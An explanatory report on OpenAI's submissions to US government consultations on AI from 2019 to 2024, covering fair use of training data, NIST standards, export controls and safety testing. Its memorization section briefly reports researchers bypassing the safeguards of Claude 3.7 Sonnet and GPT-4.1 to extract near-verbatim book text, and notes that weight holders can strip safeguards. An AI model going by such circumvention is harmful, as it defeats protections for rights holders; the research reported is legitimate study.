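# OpenAI's submissions to US government consultations on AI, 2019 to 2024

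## How US agency consultations work and what OpenAI filed

OpenAI has been answering US government requests for public comment on AI since about January 2019. By the end of 2024 it had written to five federal agencies about copyright in training data, technical standards, export controls, safety testing, the electricity supply of data centers, and open weights (the release of a model's trained parameters, so that anyone can run and modify it). Four of the agencies belong to the Department of Commerce, and the fifth, the Copyright Office, is part of the Library of Congress.

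The filings are advocacy, and most are short. But each records OpenAI's position on a question the government chose, at a known or approximately known date. OpenAI's researchers had already published on several of the same subjects.

### From notice to public file

A consultation begins with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The agency lists its questions, sets a deadline and opens a docket, a numbered public file for the notice and the answers. Some agencies call the notice a request for comment and others a request for information, but the difference does not matter here.

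OpenAI's first copyright filing responded to a typical agency consultation. On October 30, 2019, the US Patent and Trademark Office put thirteen questions to the public in its *Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2019), with answers due by email on December 16. The office warned people to leave out phone numbers and similar information because the comments would be open to public inspection, and said that the questions did not mean it had taken a position. Respondents did not have to answer every question, and OpenAI answered only the third, on whether existing law deals adequately with AI systems that learn from copyrighted material.

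USPTO later posted about a hundred comments on its website, including those from OpenAI, the Motion Picture Association, Getty Images and the Authors Guild. The precedent OpenAI relied on most was a lawsuit the Authors Guild had lost against Google. Ben Sobel, a legal scholar whose work OpenAI quoted at length, also filed a comment.

Later inquiries drew far more comments. In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, asked how to hold AI developers accountable. It received roughly 1,447 written comments (NTIA, 2023). The Copyright Office had received more than 9,700 by early November of that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top AI Firms Tell Copyright Office Model Training is Fair Use* (2023). It also accepted replies to those comments, and the update *Extension for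 comments on copyright and artificial intelligence* gave deadlines of October 30 for initial comments and November 29 for replies. One company's letter was a tiny share of the comments, but very few commenters had built a frontier model, so an agency writing about such models had good reason to read those few closely.

### What the agency owes in return

An agency that only asks for comment does not have to reply to a particular commenter or explain why it rejected an argument. In its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), NTIA said it would rely on the answers, along with other public engagement, in drafting a report. For its open-weights inquiry the following year, NTIA planned a report to the president, and it published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) about four months after comments closed. In *Copyright Office Issues Notice of Inquiry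 on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the U.S. Copyright Office said it would use the record to advise Congress, inform its regulatory work and offer information to the courts and the public.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to issue a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, take comments on it, consider them and explain the basis of the final rule. In a rulemaking, unlike a request for comment, the agency is legally required to respond to significant comments, and courts can strike down the rule if it fails to.

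None of the filings in the table below answered a proposed rule. The nearest were two on export controls, which went to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security in response to "advance notices of proposed rulemaking". An agency issues an advance notice when it expects to regulate but has no text yet. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), the bureau said it expected the process to end in proposed rules adding new entries to its list of controlled exports. (Export controls are exempt from most of the 1946 act, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 separately requires notice and comment when the government identifies emerging technologies to control.)

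A company can also talk to officials directly. Lawyers call such a meeting *ex parte*, meaning that only one side is present, and the Copyright Office requires the visitor to file a written summary afterwards. OpenAI's *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024) describes a thirty-minute meeting on May 28, 2024, between two people from OpenAI and fourteen from the office. The letter is dated a week later. It is useful, but unlike a docketed comment, it gives only one side of a conversation, because OpenAI reported what its own people said and left out what the officials asked or answered.

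### The policy team in 2019 and what it had published

In a submission to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards, OpenAI (2019) called itself a research company working on AI capabilities, AI safety and policy. It said its policy work advocated informed, international policymaking led by governments. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, was policy director. His colleagues, including Miles Brundage, Amanda Askell, Irene Solaiman and Cullen O'Keefe, wrote research papers, often with many outside co-authors. Four publications from 2018 to 2020 address many of the same topics as OpenAI's submissions.

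The earliest is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (26 authors at 14 institutions). Brundage was still at Oxford, and Clark was one of the OpenAI co-authors. The paper forecasts how AI would help attackers, for example by automating tailored phishing emails or faking video, and urges researchers to think about misuse before publishing. It also suggests exploring central access, where outsiders use a system without getting a copy of it. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in roughly that way two years later.

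In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November. OpenAI called this a staged release, in which the gaps between versions gave people time to study the effects of each. Five years later, OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that it had been unsure whether people would use the model for things like phishing, and that it released the full weights once it "did not observe significant misuse effects".

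Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues gave the evidence in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (November 2019). Readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next-largest model's, a detection program caught about 95% of the full model's text, and the team had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The last finding is weaker than it sounds, because a developer could easily miss misuse of weights it has released. OpenAI pointed out in the same 2024 comment that attackers who run a downloaded model on their own hardware never deal with the developer.

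In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield worried that competition between companies could create a collective action problem. Each company might prefer that everyone spend more on safety, yet cut its own spending for fear of falling behind. They proposed that companies work together on shared research problems, open more of their development to oversight and create incentives to follow common standards.

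*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and nearly sixty colleagues, is the most concrete of the four. Outsiders cannot check most of what an AI company says about its own systems, and the paper lists ten ways to change that. One is a task force to work out how third parties could audit AI systems and who would pay. Another is for companies to run red teaming exercises, in which people deliberately probe a system for harmful abilities or outputs, and to share what they learn. The paper also recommends that at least one laboratory measure precisely how much computing power ("compute") a single project uses, and that governments buy more compute for academics, who could then test industry's claims.

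### The known submissions

Several of OpenAI's filings carry no date. Its comment to the patent office may well date from 2020, although people often assign it to 2019, presumably because the docket number contains that year. In a second notice under the same title, USPTO (2019) moved the deadline from December 16, 2019 to January 10, 2020. OpenAI's *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence* cites the November 2019 version of the Solaiman report, so OpenAI finished the comment in November 2019 or later and, if it met the extended deadline, by January 10, 2020.

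The same reasoning works for OpenAI's *Comments on the March 17, 2022 Initial Draft* of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. In these comments, OpenAI cited a paper from April 2022. Comments were due on April 29, according to the law firm Covington's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022).

OpenAI's export control filings also have to be pieced together from several sources. Microsoft (2020) announced on November 10, 2020 that it and OpenAI had filed a joint comment the day before. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) had extended the deadline by two weeks to November 9. A footnote to Microsoft's announcement lists a separate OpenAI comment from the bureau's earlier round, which closed on January 10, 2019, according to JD Supra's *Comment Deadline Fast Approaching*.

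The remaining filings are easier to date. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) and its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) are both dated. Its *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth* is undated, but OpenAI (2024) posted it on its website under the date November 4. The table lists the known submissions, but agency dockets may well hold others.

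| Date | Agency | Question | Main request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due January 10, 2019 | Bureau of Industry and Security | Which emerging technologies need export controls? | Do not rely on traditional controls alone, as Microsoft sums up this and other comments | OpenAI; names not known |
| June 10, 2019 | NIST | What technical standards does AI need? | Build an AI safety testbed and lead on international standards | OpenAI; no name shown |
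| November 2019 to January 2020 | Patent and Trademark Office | Does current law deal adequately with training on copyrighted works? | Settle with authority that training is fair use | OpenAI: Cullen O'Keefe, David Lansky, Jack Clark, Christine Payne |
| November 9, 2020 | Bureau of Industry and Security | Which foundational technologies need export controls? | Restrict users and uses, with controls inside the technology itself | Microsoft and OpenAI jointly; no name shown |
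| Probably April 2022 | NIST | What is missing from the draft AI risk framework? | Add alignment with human values and intentions as a guiding principle | OpenAI; no name shown |
| June 12, 2023 | NTIA | How can government and others hold AI developers accountable? | Develop registration and licensing (government permits) for the most capable future models | OpenAI; no name shown |
| Due October 30, 2023; public by November 2 | Copyright Office | Does AI call for new copyright legislation or regulation? | Treat training as fair use, as Bloomberg Law reported | OpenAI; names not known |
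| February 2, 2024 | NIST | How should NIST carry out its tasks under the executive order on AI? | Measure a model's risks against what people can already do without it | OpenAI: Anna Adeola Makanju |
| March 27, 2024 | NTIA | What should policy be on open weights? | Expect catastrophic-risk assessments only for the costliest models, open or closed | OpenAI; no name shown |
| Meeting May 28, 2024; letter June 4 | Copyright Office | Same study as in 2023 | Consider a safe harbor for providers of synthetic media tools | OpenAI: Tom Rubin |
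| November 4, 2024 | NTIA | How can the US expand data centers securely? | Offer incentives and ease permitting | OpenAI: Benjamin Schwartz |

OpenAI did not respond to at least one clearly relevant consultation. In 2021 the government asked how to set up a national research resource that would give academics computing power and data, similar to what *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had called for a year earlier. The 84 collected responses to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and National Science Foundation's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021) include submissions from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, but none from OpenAI. Clark and other former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic that year. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (2023) also invited comments on a national AI strategy by July 7, 2023. No OpenAI response is known,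 though the docket may contain one.

### From researchers to global affairs

Four people signed the patent office comment. O'Keefe and Clark came from the policy team, and Lansky was general counsel. Payne, a member of the technical staff, worked on systems like MuseNet, a music generator that the comment uses as an example, and had written OpenAI's announcement of it. OpenAI had no product on sale at that point. It began selling access to GPT-3, its first product, later in 2020.

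The jobs of the people named in 2024 reflect how OpenAI had changed as a company. Makanju was vice president of global affairs, Rubin was chief of intellectual property and content, and Schwartz worked on infrastructure partnerships and policy. Chan Park, who joined Rubin at the Copyright Office, headed policy and partnerships for the US and Canada.

It is less clear how much can be inferred from the change in job titles. Seven of the eleven rows name no individual, including every filing between the patent office comment and Makanju's letter, so the signatures don't show when the change happened. They also don't show who drafted the filings. Research staff probably supplied the detail on experimental design and red teaming practice in Makanju's letter. OpenAI's descriptions of itself changed in the same direction as the job titles, though. It was a "research company" to NIST in 2019 and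 a "research and deployment company" in 2022. In November 2024, Schwartz did not introduce the company and opened with America's lead in AI.

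## Training on copyrighted works: the patent office inquiry and the Copyright Office study

Developers copy text when they download, store and process it to train a language model. In the United States, copyright protects most of what people post online from the moment they write it, so a developer without permission needs a legal defense. OpenAI has relied on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission, since at least its comment to the patent office.

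OpenAI's *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection* argues that training is fair use under current law, that good policy supports that result, and that someone with authority should resolve the remaining uncertainty because it is costly. OpenAI mostly set aside whether a model's outputs infringe, though much of the later dispute has been about outputs.

### The four factors, worked on GPT-2

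OpenAI's main example was GPT-2, which it had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from more than 8 million web documents. The average document was about 5 kilobytes, or several hundred words.

Courts first consider the purpose of the copying and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new instead of replacing the original. People wrote the pages in GPT-2's training set for other people to read, while OpenAI copied them so that a program could learn patterns. OpenAI called this "non-expressive" use, adopting the legal scholar Matthew Sag's idea of copying works for machines to analyze rather than for people to read, view or hear. It added that nobody could read a particular page by studying the model or its outputs. It gave little weight to commercial motives because the Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that the more transformative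 a use is, the less such motives matter.

The nature of the copied work (roughly, whether it is fact or fiction) rarely decides a case, and OpenAI spent two short paragraphs on it. The amount copied was a harder problem, since training sets often contain nearly all of each work. OpenAI answered that the relevant amount is how much of the work the public can then access, and outsiders could not read the training set. It also argued that the copying was necessary, citing a chart that shows a language model's error falling as its training data grow. In a footnote, it conceded that losing any single work would hardly matter, but said a ruling against training would remove a large part of the data at once.

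On the remaining factor, harm to the market for the work, OpenAI argued that authors lose no audience when only machines consume the copies. It addressed harm from a model's outputs separately, as a policy question.

OpenAI's main precedent was *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Google had scanned tens of millions of books without permission and let people search them and see short snippets. The federal appeals court in New York held that this was fair use, even though Google was a business and had copied whole books. OpenAI argued that training is more transformative because GPT-2 learned from a whole collection and produced new text, while Google's tool helped people find existing books.

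But that difference can also count against OpenAI, because a search result leads readers to a book, while a generated article may be read instead of the book. OpenAI quoted a 2009 article in which Sag excused copying that is "incapable of giving rise to any expressive communication", but GPT-2 was built to write text for people.

### How often models repeat their training text

OpenAI said that well-constructed systems "generally do not regenerate, in any nontrivial portion, unaltered data" from a particular training work. It attributed such repetition to overfitting, in which a model memorizes its examples instead of learning the patterns behind them.

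About a year later, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). Two of the twelve authors worked at OpenAI. The team generated 600,000 samples from the largest version of the model, used several automatic measures to pick out 1,800 that looked memorized, and checked them against the web and, with OpenAI's help, the training set. Of the 1,800, 604 contained memorized text, including 109 from news stories. That is a tiny share of the 600,000 samples, but the team checked only the 1,800, so it could not say how much memorized text it had missed. GPT-2 had memorized some passages even though it was not overfit in the usual sense, since it predicted unseen text almost as well as its training text. This finding damaged OpenAI's explanation more than the count did. The team also found that larger versions of the model memorized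 more.

Later studies recovered nearly whole books. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that the largest open-weights models they tested had not memorized most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few famous ones almost entirely. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only after they bypassed its safeguards. They also had to bypass the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after about 4%.

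The researchers the Authors Guild hired to extract text from Google's snippet search never recovered more than 16% of a book, in scattered fragments, and the court thought that was too little to replace the book. GPT-4.1 falls below that figure, and the other three models are far above it. But the court did not set 16% as a limit, and ordinary users don't extract novels this way. OpenAI's premise holds for most works and uses but fails for some popular texts, which are often the valuable ones.

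OpenAI called such repetition a rare bug in January 2024, after the New York Times had filed a lawsuit with a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in nine German songs, both by storing the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in answers. German law has no fair use doctrine, so the ruling is of limited help in predicting how an American court would rule.

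### Harm from outputs that copy nothing

On policy, OpenAI argued that copyright barriers would hold back useful systems, from translation to code completion, and could drive developers abroad. Ben Sobel's *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis* (2017) had argued that forbidding training on copyrighted works could waste the technology's social value, but that permitting it could let powerful companies use authors' work to displace them. OpenAI used Sobel's point about the value that forbidding training could waste.

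OpenAI argued that different problems called for different remedies. Copyright owners could sue over an output that copied their work. Website owners who objected to scraping could use contract law, block particular visitors or post a robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated crawlers should not visit. If a model displaced authors and cost them their income without copying anyone's expression, OpenAI said the remedy was taxation and redistribution. It cited a 1994 article by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who argue that an income tax redistributes money more efficiently than legal rules do.

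I don't think that article is enough to support the argument. Kaplow and Shavell wrote about rules used to move money from rich to poor, while copyright is meant to give people a reason to create. If cheap machine-written books take away the income that leads people to write, society may lose future books and still have to decide whom to compensate. OpenAI also proposed no tax or fund, so authors would have given up a possible legal claim for a program that did not exist.

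OpenAI's claim about uncertainty is one paragraph long and gives no cost figures. OpenAI wanted the question resolved "by holding training AI systems to be fair use", but a clear ruling against training would end the uncertainty just as well. The patent office could not settle the question either way, because that was up to Congress or the courts.

### What OpenAI told the Copyright Office

By the time of the Copyright Office study in 2023, OpenAI was selling ChatGPT and facing lawsuits from authors. In its written comment that October, OpenAI again defended training as fair use, according to Bloomberg Law. The letter about the May 2024 meeting focuses less on doctrine and more on what OpenAI was doing for copyright owners.

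The centerpiece was Media Manager, a planned tool that would let owners identify their works and say whether OpenAI could train on them. A robots.txt file covers only the website that hosts it, so it does not help a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites. Media Manager was supposed to recognize a work by how it looked or sounded, wherever it appeared. OpenAI said the tool would launch in early 2025.

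OpenAI missed that date. TechCrunch reported on January 1, 2025 that the company had still not released the tool, and quoted a former employee who could not remember anyone working on it. OpenAI does not appear to have released it since.

OpenAI also told the office that it respected robots.txt, avoided sites it knew to have paywalls and excluded known piracy sites. These statements describe its crawling in 2024 but not the sources of its earlier training data. The authors suing OpenAI say it downloaded books from the pirate library LibGen.

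OpenAI said it did not make deals solely for publicly available data. It said it paid for material that was not public, such as archives, and for uses in its products that "would exceed fair use", such as showing long excerpts in an answer. It also said deals could not supply enough data to train an advanced model. Courts may count lost license fees as market harm if a market for such licenses exists or is likely to develop. If OpenAI pays only for access and display, its contracts are weaker evidence of a market for training licenses.

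The rest of the meeting was about imitating people's voices. OpenAI had built Voice Engine, a model that could copy a voice from a 15-second recording, and was letting only a few partners test it. OpenAI supported legal protection against deceptive imitations, but asked the office to consider a safe harbor (protection from liability) for providers that do not induce abuse and that actively monitor for it. Eight days earlier, the actor Scarlett Johansson had complained publicly that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers. The letter does not mention her complaint. In July 2024 the office recommended a federal law against unauthorized digital replicas, with a safe harbor for online services that remove them after notice.

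### The rights holders' answer

After the Copyright Office again extended its deadline for replies, publishers criticized the technology companies' first comments in their own replies. The Association of American Publishers' *Reply Comments* (2023) declared "forceful opposition" to what it called flawed and inaccurate assertions. The News/Media Alliance (2023), which represents news publishers, objected that developers were crediting generative models with the benefits of AI in general. It asked the office to state that copying for commercial generative AI training is typically not fair use.

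Rights holders' best new authority was *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2023. Warhol had made portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed one of them to a magazine. The court held that the license did not have a transformative purpose, because both pictures were used to illustrate magazine stories about Prince and Warhol's new style and meaning were not enough by themselves to outweigh that. The Copyright Alliance (2023), a rights holders' group, used the ruling to argue that a transformative purpose does not settle whether a use is fair.

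*Warhol* weakens part of OpenAI's 2019 argument because novelty now counts for less, and OpenAI had stressed that its models create "entirely novel media". But OpenAI also wrote in a footnote that a new purpose matters more than new expression, which fits *Warhol* well. The dispute is then over how to describe the purpose of the copying. OpenAI can say that it copied articles to extract patterns, while a newspaper can say that OpenAI copied them to build a product that answers readers' questions about the news.

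Some authors sided with the developers. The Authors Alliance (2023) told the office that market harm should mean harm to the particular work copied, not to similar works or the author's other books.

### The 2025 report and rulings

The Copyright Office published its conclusions on training in a pre-publication report on May 9, 2025. It found that much training is likely to be transformative, but rejected the argument that training is inherently non-expressive, reasoning that language models learn how authors choose and arrange words. It also accepted that a large volume of competing outputs could count as market harm even if no output copied a particular work. Whether training is fair use would depend on the works, their source, the purpose and the controls on outputs. In the office's view, commercial training on vast numbers of works to make competing content, especially from pirated copies,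 would go beyond established fair use. The report does not bind courts. The White House dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report was published.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in June 2025 on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use. He held that Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books was a separate use and was not fair. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of market harm, but said that training without permission would probably be illegal in most cases.

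The judges disagreed about the harm that OpenAI had left to the tax system. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competing works. Chhabria thought "market dilution", in which machine-written works crowd out human ones, could be the strongest argument against fair use. Memorization played little part in either decision. The authors in *Bartz* did not allege that Claude had given users infringing text, and Meta's model would not produce more than 50 words of the plaintiffs' books.

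### The 2026 appeal and the cases against OpenAI

The first appellate ruling on AI training went against the developer. Ross Intelligence had used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, to train a competing search engine. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly and used the material for "a highly similar purpose".

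Ross was in some ways better placed than OpenAI. As Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) explains, its engine used the headnotes to learn how to find relevant court opinions and generated no new content. That is close to the purely analytical copying OpenAI had described in 2019, but Ross still lost. The decision does not bind courts in New York, and the judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

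No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI's own training was fair use. A dozen lawsuits, including ones by the Authors Guild and the New York Times, are now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, and in September 2026 the parties asked him to decide without a trial (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). By late November they had finished their written arguments and were waiting for a hearing date (Authors Guild, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026). Stein must follow *Authors Guild v. Google* because the appeals court above his own decided it.

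News publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). US law normally sets a minimum of $750 in damages for each infringed work, so the minimum would be about $8.1 billion if OpenAI lost on all of them and the court counted each separately.

Stein has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that *Google* is distinguishable and that a market for training licenses already exists. Its evidence includes OpenAI's own deals with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer. Sag, whose theory OpenAI used in 2019, filed in support of neither party but takes OpenAI's side on most points. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argues that licenses for access do not prove a broader market, that licensing at internet scale is impossible, and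 that market dilution is too speculative and collective a harm for individual copyright claims. He accepts that lawful access to the works may matter in some cases.

According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation told the court that training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers likely was not. OpenAI had made a similar distinction in 2024, when it told the Copyright Office that long excerpts would exceed fair use. The court could rule for OpenAI on training and against it on some of what ChatGPT does.

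### The freedom to learn

In March 2025, before the two San Francisco rulings, OpenAI made its copyright case to the White House, which was preparing an AI action plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, repeated the old legal argument in a few sentences, saying that models learn patterns and do not erode the value of existing works. Most of the copyright chapter is about other countries. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

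In 2019, OpenAI mentioned the risk of driving innovation abroad in one clause quoted from Sobel. Lehane later made it a question of national security. National security is a reason for Congress or the president to protect training, but it is less useful in court, where the four fair use factors concern the use and its effect on the copyrighted work. Lehane also did not show that data would decide the contest with China, and his document also lists energy, talent and money among China's advantages.

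The submission is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier filings. In 2019 OpenAI expected courts to find training fair "straightforwardly", but Lehane listed the United States among the democracies that "do not clearly protect AI training by statute". He also criticized the European Union for letting rights holders opt out, saying this made access to data less predictable. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had promised the Copyright Office an opt-out tool. A voluntary tool is different from a legal right, but one that worked as OpenAI described would also have reduced the data available to the company.

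Lehane asked the government to press other countries not to impose their copyright rules on American companies, to open up more government data, and to monitor domestic litigation, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk". The Justice Department has since done so in OpenAI's own case, telling Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. It is hard to know how much OpenAI's request influenced this. Google had also defended fair use in its submission on the action plan, and President Trump said in July 2025 that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article their models learn from.

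## Standards, export controls and safety testing: submissions to NIST and the export control agency

In May 2019, NIST asked which technical standards AI needed. OpenAI replied that developers did not yet agree on how to assure the safety of an AI system. Most of its advice to NIST, in both 2019 and 2024, was about measurement.

### Forecasts, simulated hazards and a testbed

OpenAI's June 2019 comment proposed a standard for forecasts of AI capabilities. Governments and companies plan around these forecasts, and when forecasters disagree it is hard to know whom to believe. OpenAI asked NIST to define a good track record and a well-formed prediction, meaning one with an unambiguous event, a deadline and a numerical probability. The comment cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose team had won a US intelligence agency's forecasting competition.

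The track record would use a rule such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. OpenAI's example was a forecast that gave Bashar al-Assad a 5% chance of losing the Syrian presidency before January 1, 2020. He stayed in office, so the forecast scored 0.05², or 0.0025. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. If he had lost office, the 5% forecast would have scored 0.9025. The rule also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 30% likely expects a score of 0.21 from saying 30%, but 0.25 from saying 10%.

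A single Brier score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so a forecaster needs many, and OpenAI specified that they should come from the same domain. That condition matters for AI because skill in other subjects may not carry over. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which puts the Brier score for that forecast above 0.95. Scoring forecasts under a standard would have revealed the error, but only three years later, and many questions that matter to policymakers take longer to resolve.

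OpenAI also wanted shared environments for testing "safe exploration". Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and some errors, such as a factory robot hitting a worker, are unacceptable even during training. OpenAI described an unpublished project that put a simulated agent in virtual environments full of hazards, and suggested that researchers might one day agree on a standard set of such environments. The project was almost certainly Safety Gym, released five months later. *Safety Gym* (2019) describes the same kind of test and cites the NIST comment in a footnote on how governments might use it.

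Safety Gym has three simulated robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. It rewards a robot for doing its task and separately counts its collisions with clutter. OpenAI explained why with the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the developer sets the fine too low in advance, the car does best by driving recklessly. When collisions are counted separately, the developer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. The developer still has to judge what rate is acceptable, and the tests cover only hazards that someone thought to simulate. OpenAI later stopped maintaining Safety Gym as its work shifted to language models.

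The largest request was for an "AI Safety Testbed" at NIST, modeled on the agency's testbed for manufacturing robots. It would have had a computing cluster for benchmarking systems, a small robotics facility, and a suite of software tests open to everyone, including companies. OpenAI said the testbed would probably require more federal funding for safety research.

NIST's plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI*, followed in August 2019 and included part of what OpenAI had asked for, in general terms. It recommended testbeds, benchmarks and metrics for trustworthy AI, and listed OpenAI Gym, an older toolkit for reinforcement learning, among useful software. It did not recommend a dedicated safety testbed, a forecasting standard or tests of safe exploration. NIST had 97 comments to draw on and already ran testbeds, so the overlap is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the plan. NIST also warned that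 premature standards can impede innovation.

OpenAI also failed to persuade NIST to add alignment to the characteristics of trustworthy AI in its AI Risk Management Framework. The final version, from January 2023, lists seven others.

### Export controls inside the technology

The Bureau of Industry and Security had to decide what American companies should not sell freely abroad. Its 2018 notice concerned technologies so new that it had not yet evaluated their effect on national security. According to Microsoft's later summary of their comments, OpenAI, Google and the Semiconductor Industry Association responded by warning against relying on traditional controls alone.

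Microsoft and OpenAI made the fuller argument in November 2020, in a joint response to a notice on "foundational" technologies. This time the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) was looking at, among other things, items that companies could already export with few restrictions.

Traditional export controls often set a technical limit, such as a chip's speed, and restrict exports of anything above it. The companies objected that the same capability can serve good and bad purposes. For example, a facial recognition system that finds a missing child can also find a dissident. They added that limits go out of date quickly, and that foreign competitors will supply whatever American companies cannot. They preferred to restrict particular users and uses, but conceded that exporters often struggle to find out who is using a product and for what.

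They proposed building the checks into the product. The government would decide who may use a technology and for what purpose, and the product would enforce that decision continuously, not just at the time of sale. Software would verify users' identities and check whether information flows were consistent with the authorized use. Tags would extend the restrictions to anything derived from the technology. Hardware would contain a "root of trust", a secure component that must authorize code or data before either can pass through the equipment. Phones protect payments and game consoles block cheating in a similar way. AI would look for suspicious users and learn from their failed attempts. Microsoft gave GPT-3 as an example of such a technique, but did not explain how a text generator would identify a prohibited user.

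Both companies had a commercial reason to favor this plan. Microsoft had invested more than $1 billion in OpenAI (VentureBeat, 2020), and both were selling AI as an online service. Such sellers can already check accounts and monitor usage, while a performance limit might have kept their services out of some countries.

The plan's main weakness is that people can get around it. An identity check confirms who holds an account, but a prohibited buyer can use a front company. Hackers have repeatedly broken the protections on phones and game consoles. Software is even harder to protect once it leaves the seller's control. OpenAI told NTIA in 2024 that people who hold a model's weights can often remove its safeguards.

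The checks also amount to surveillance. To tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, a product has to observe what its user is doing and report the results to somebody. Every foreign hospital or newspaper would have to accept that monitoring, and a repressive government that gained control of the checks could use them against the dissidents in the companies' own example. Customers who object may buy elsewhere, and the companies would then lose markets, as they had wanted to avoid. In July 2025, after members of Congress proposed location tracking for advanced chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any and argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers.

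The bureau mostly chose performance limits instead. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips above set levels of computing performance and data transfer speed. Nvidia soon designed versions with slower connections that fell under the limits, and the bureau tightened the rule a year later. The companies were right that performance limits become outdated quickly, but officials could apply them by checking a chip's specifications, and nobody had yet built the alternative the companies proposed.

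### What OpenAI told NIST about testing in 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI assigned NIST work on dangerous capability evaluations, red teaming and synthetic media. NIST asked for advice and received nearly 250 comments.

The central principle in OpenAI's submission was to measure a model's marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the resources people already have. Search engines already lead to dangerous biological information, so a model that can recite some of it may not make anyone more dangerous. The baseline matters because if a developer compares each new model with those already on sale, each increase in risk may look small while the total grows. OpenAI avoided this problem in its own study by comparing GPT-4 with sources that did not involve AI.

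OpenAI also recommended that outside specialists help design and grade the tests, because no company employs experts in every dangerous subject. It said AI experts should take part too, since a tester who prompts a model badly will underestimate its abilities. It warned that good human trials are expensive and that researchers didn't yet know how large an effect should cause concern.

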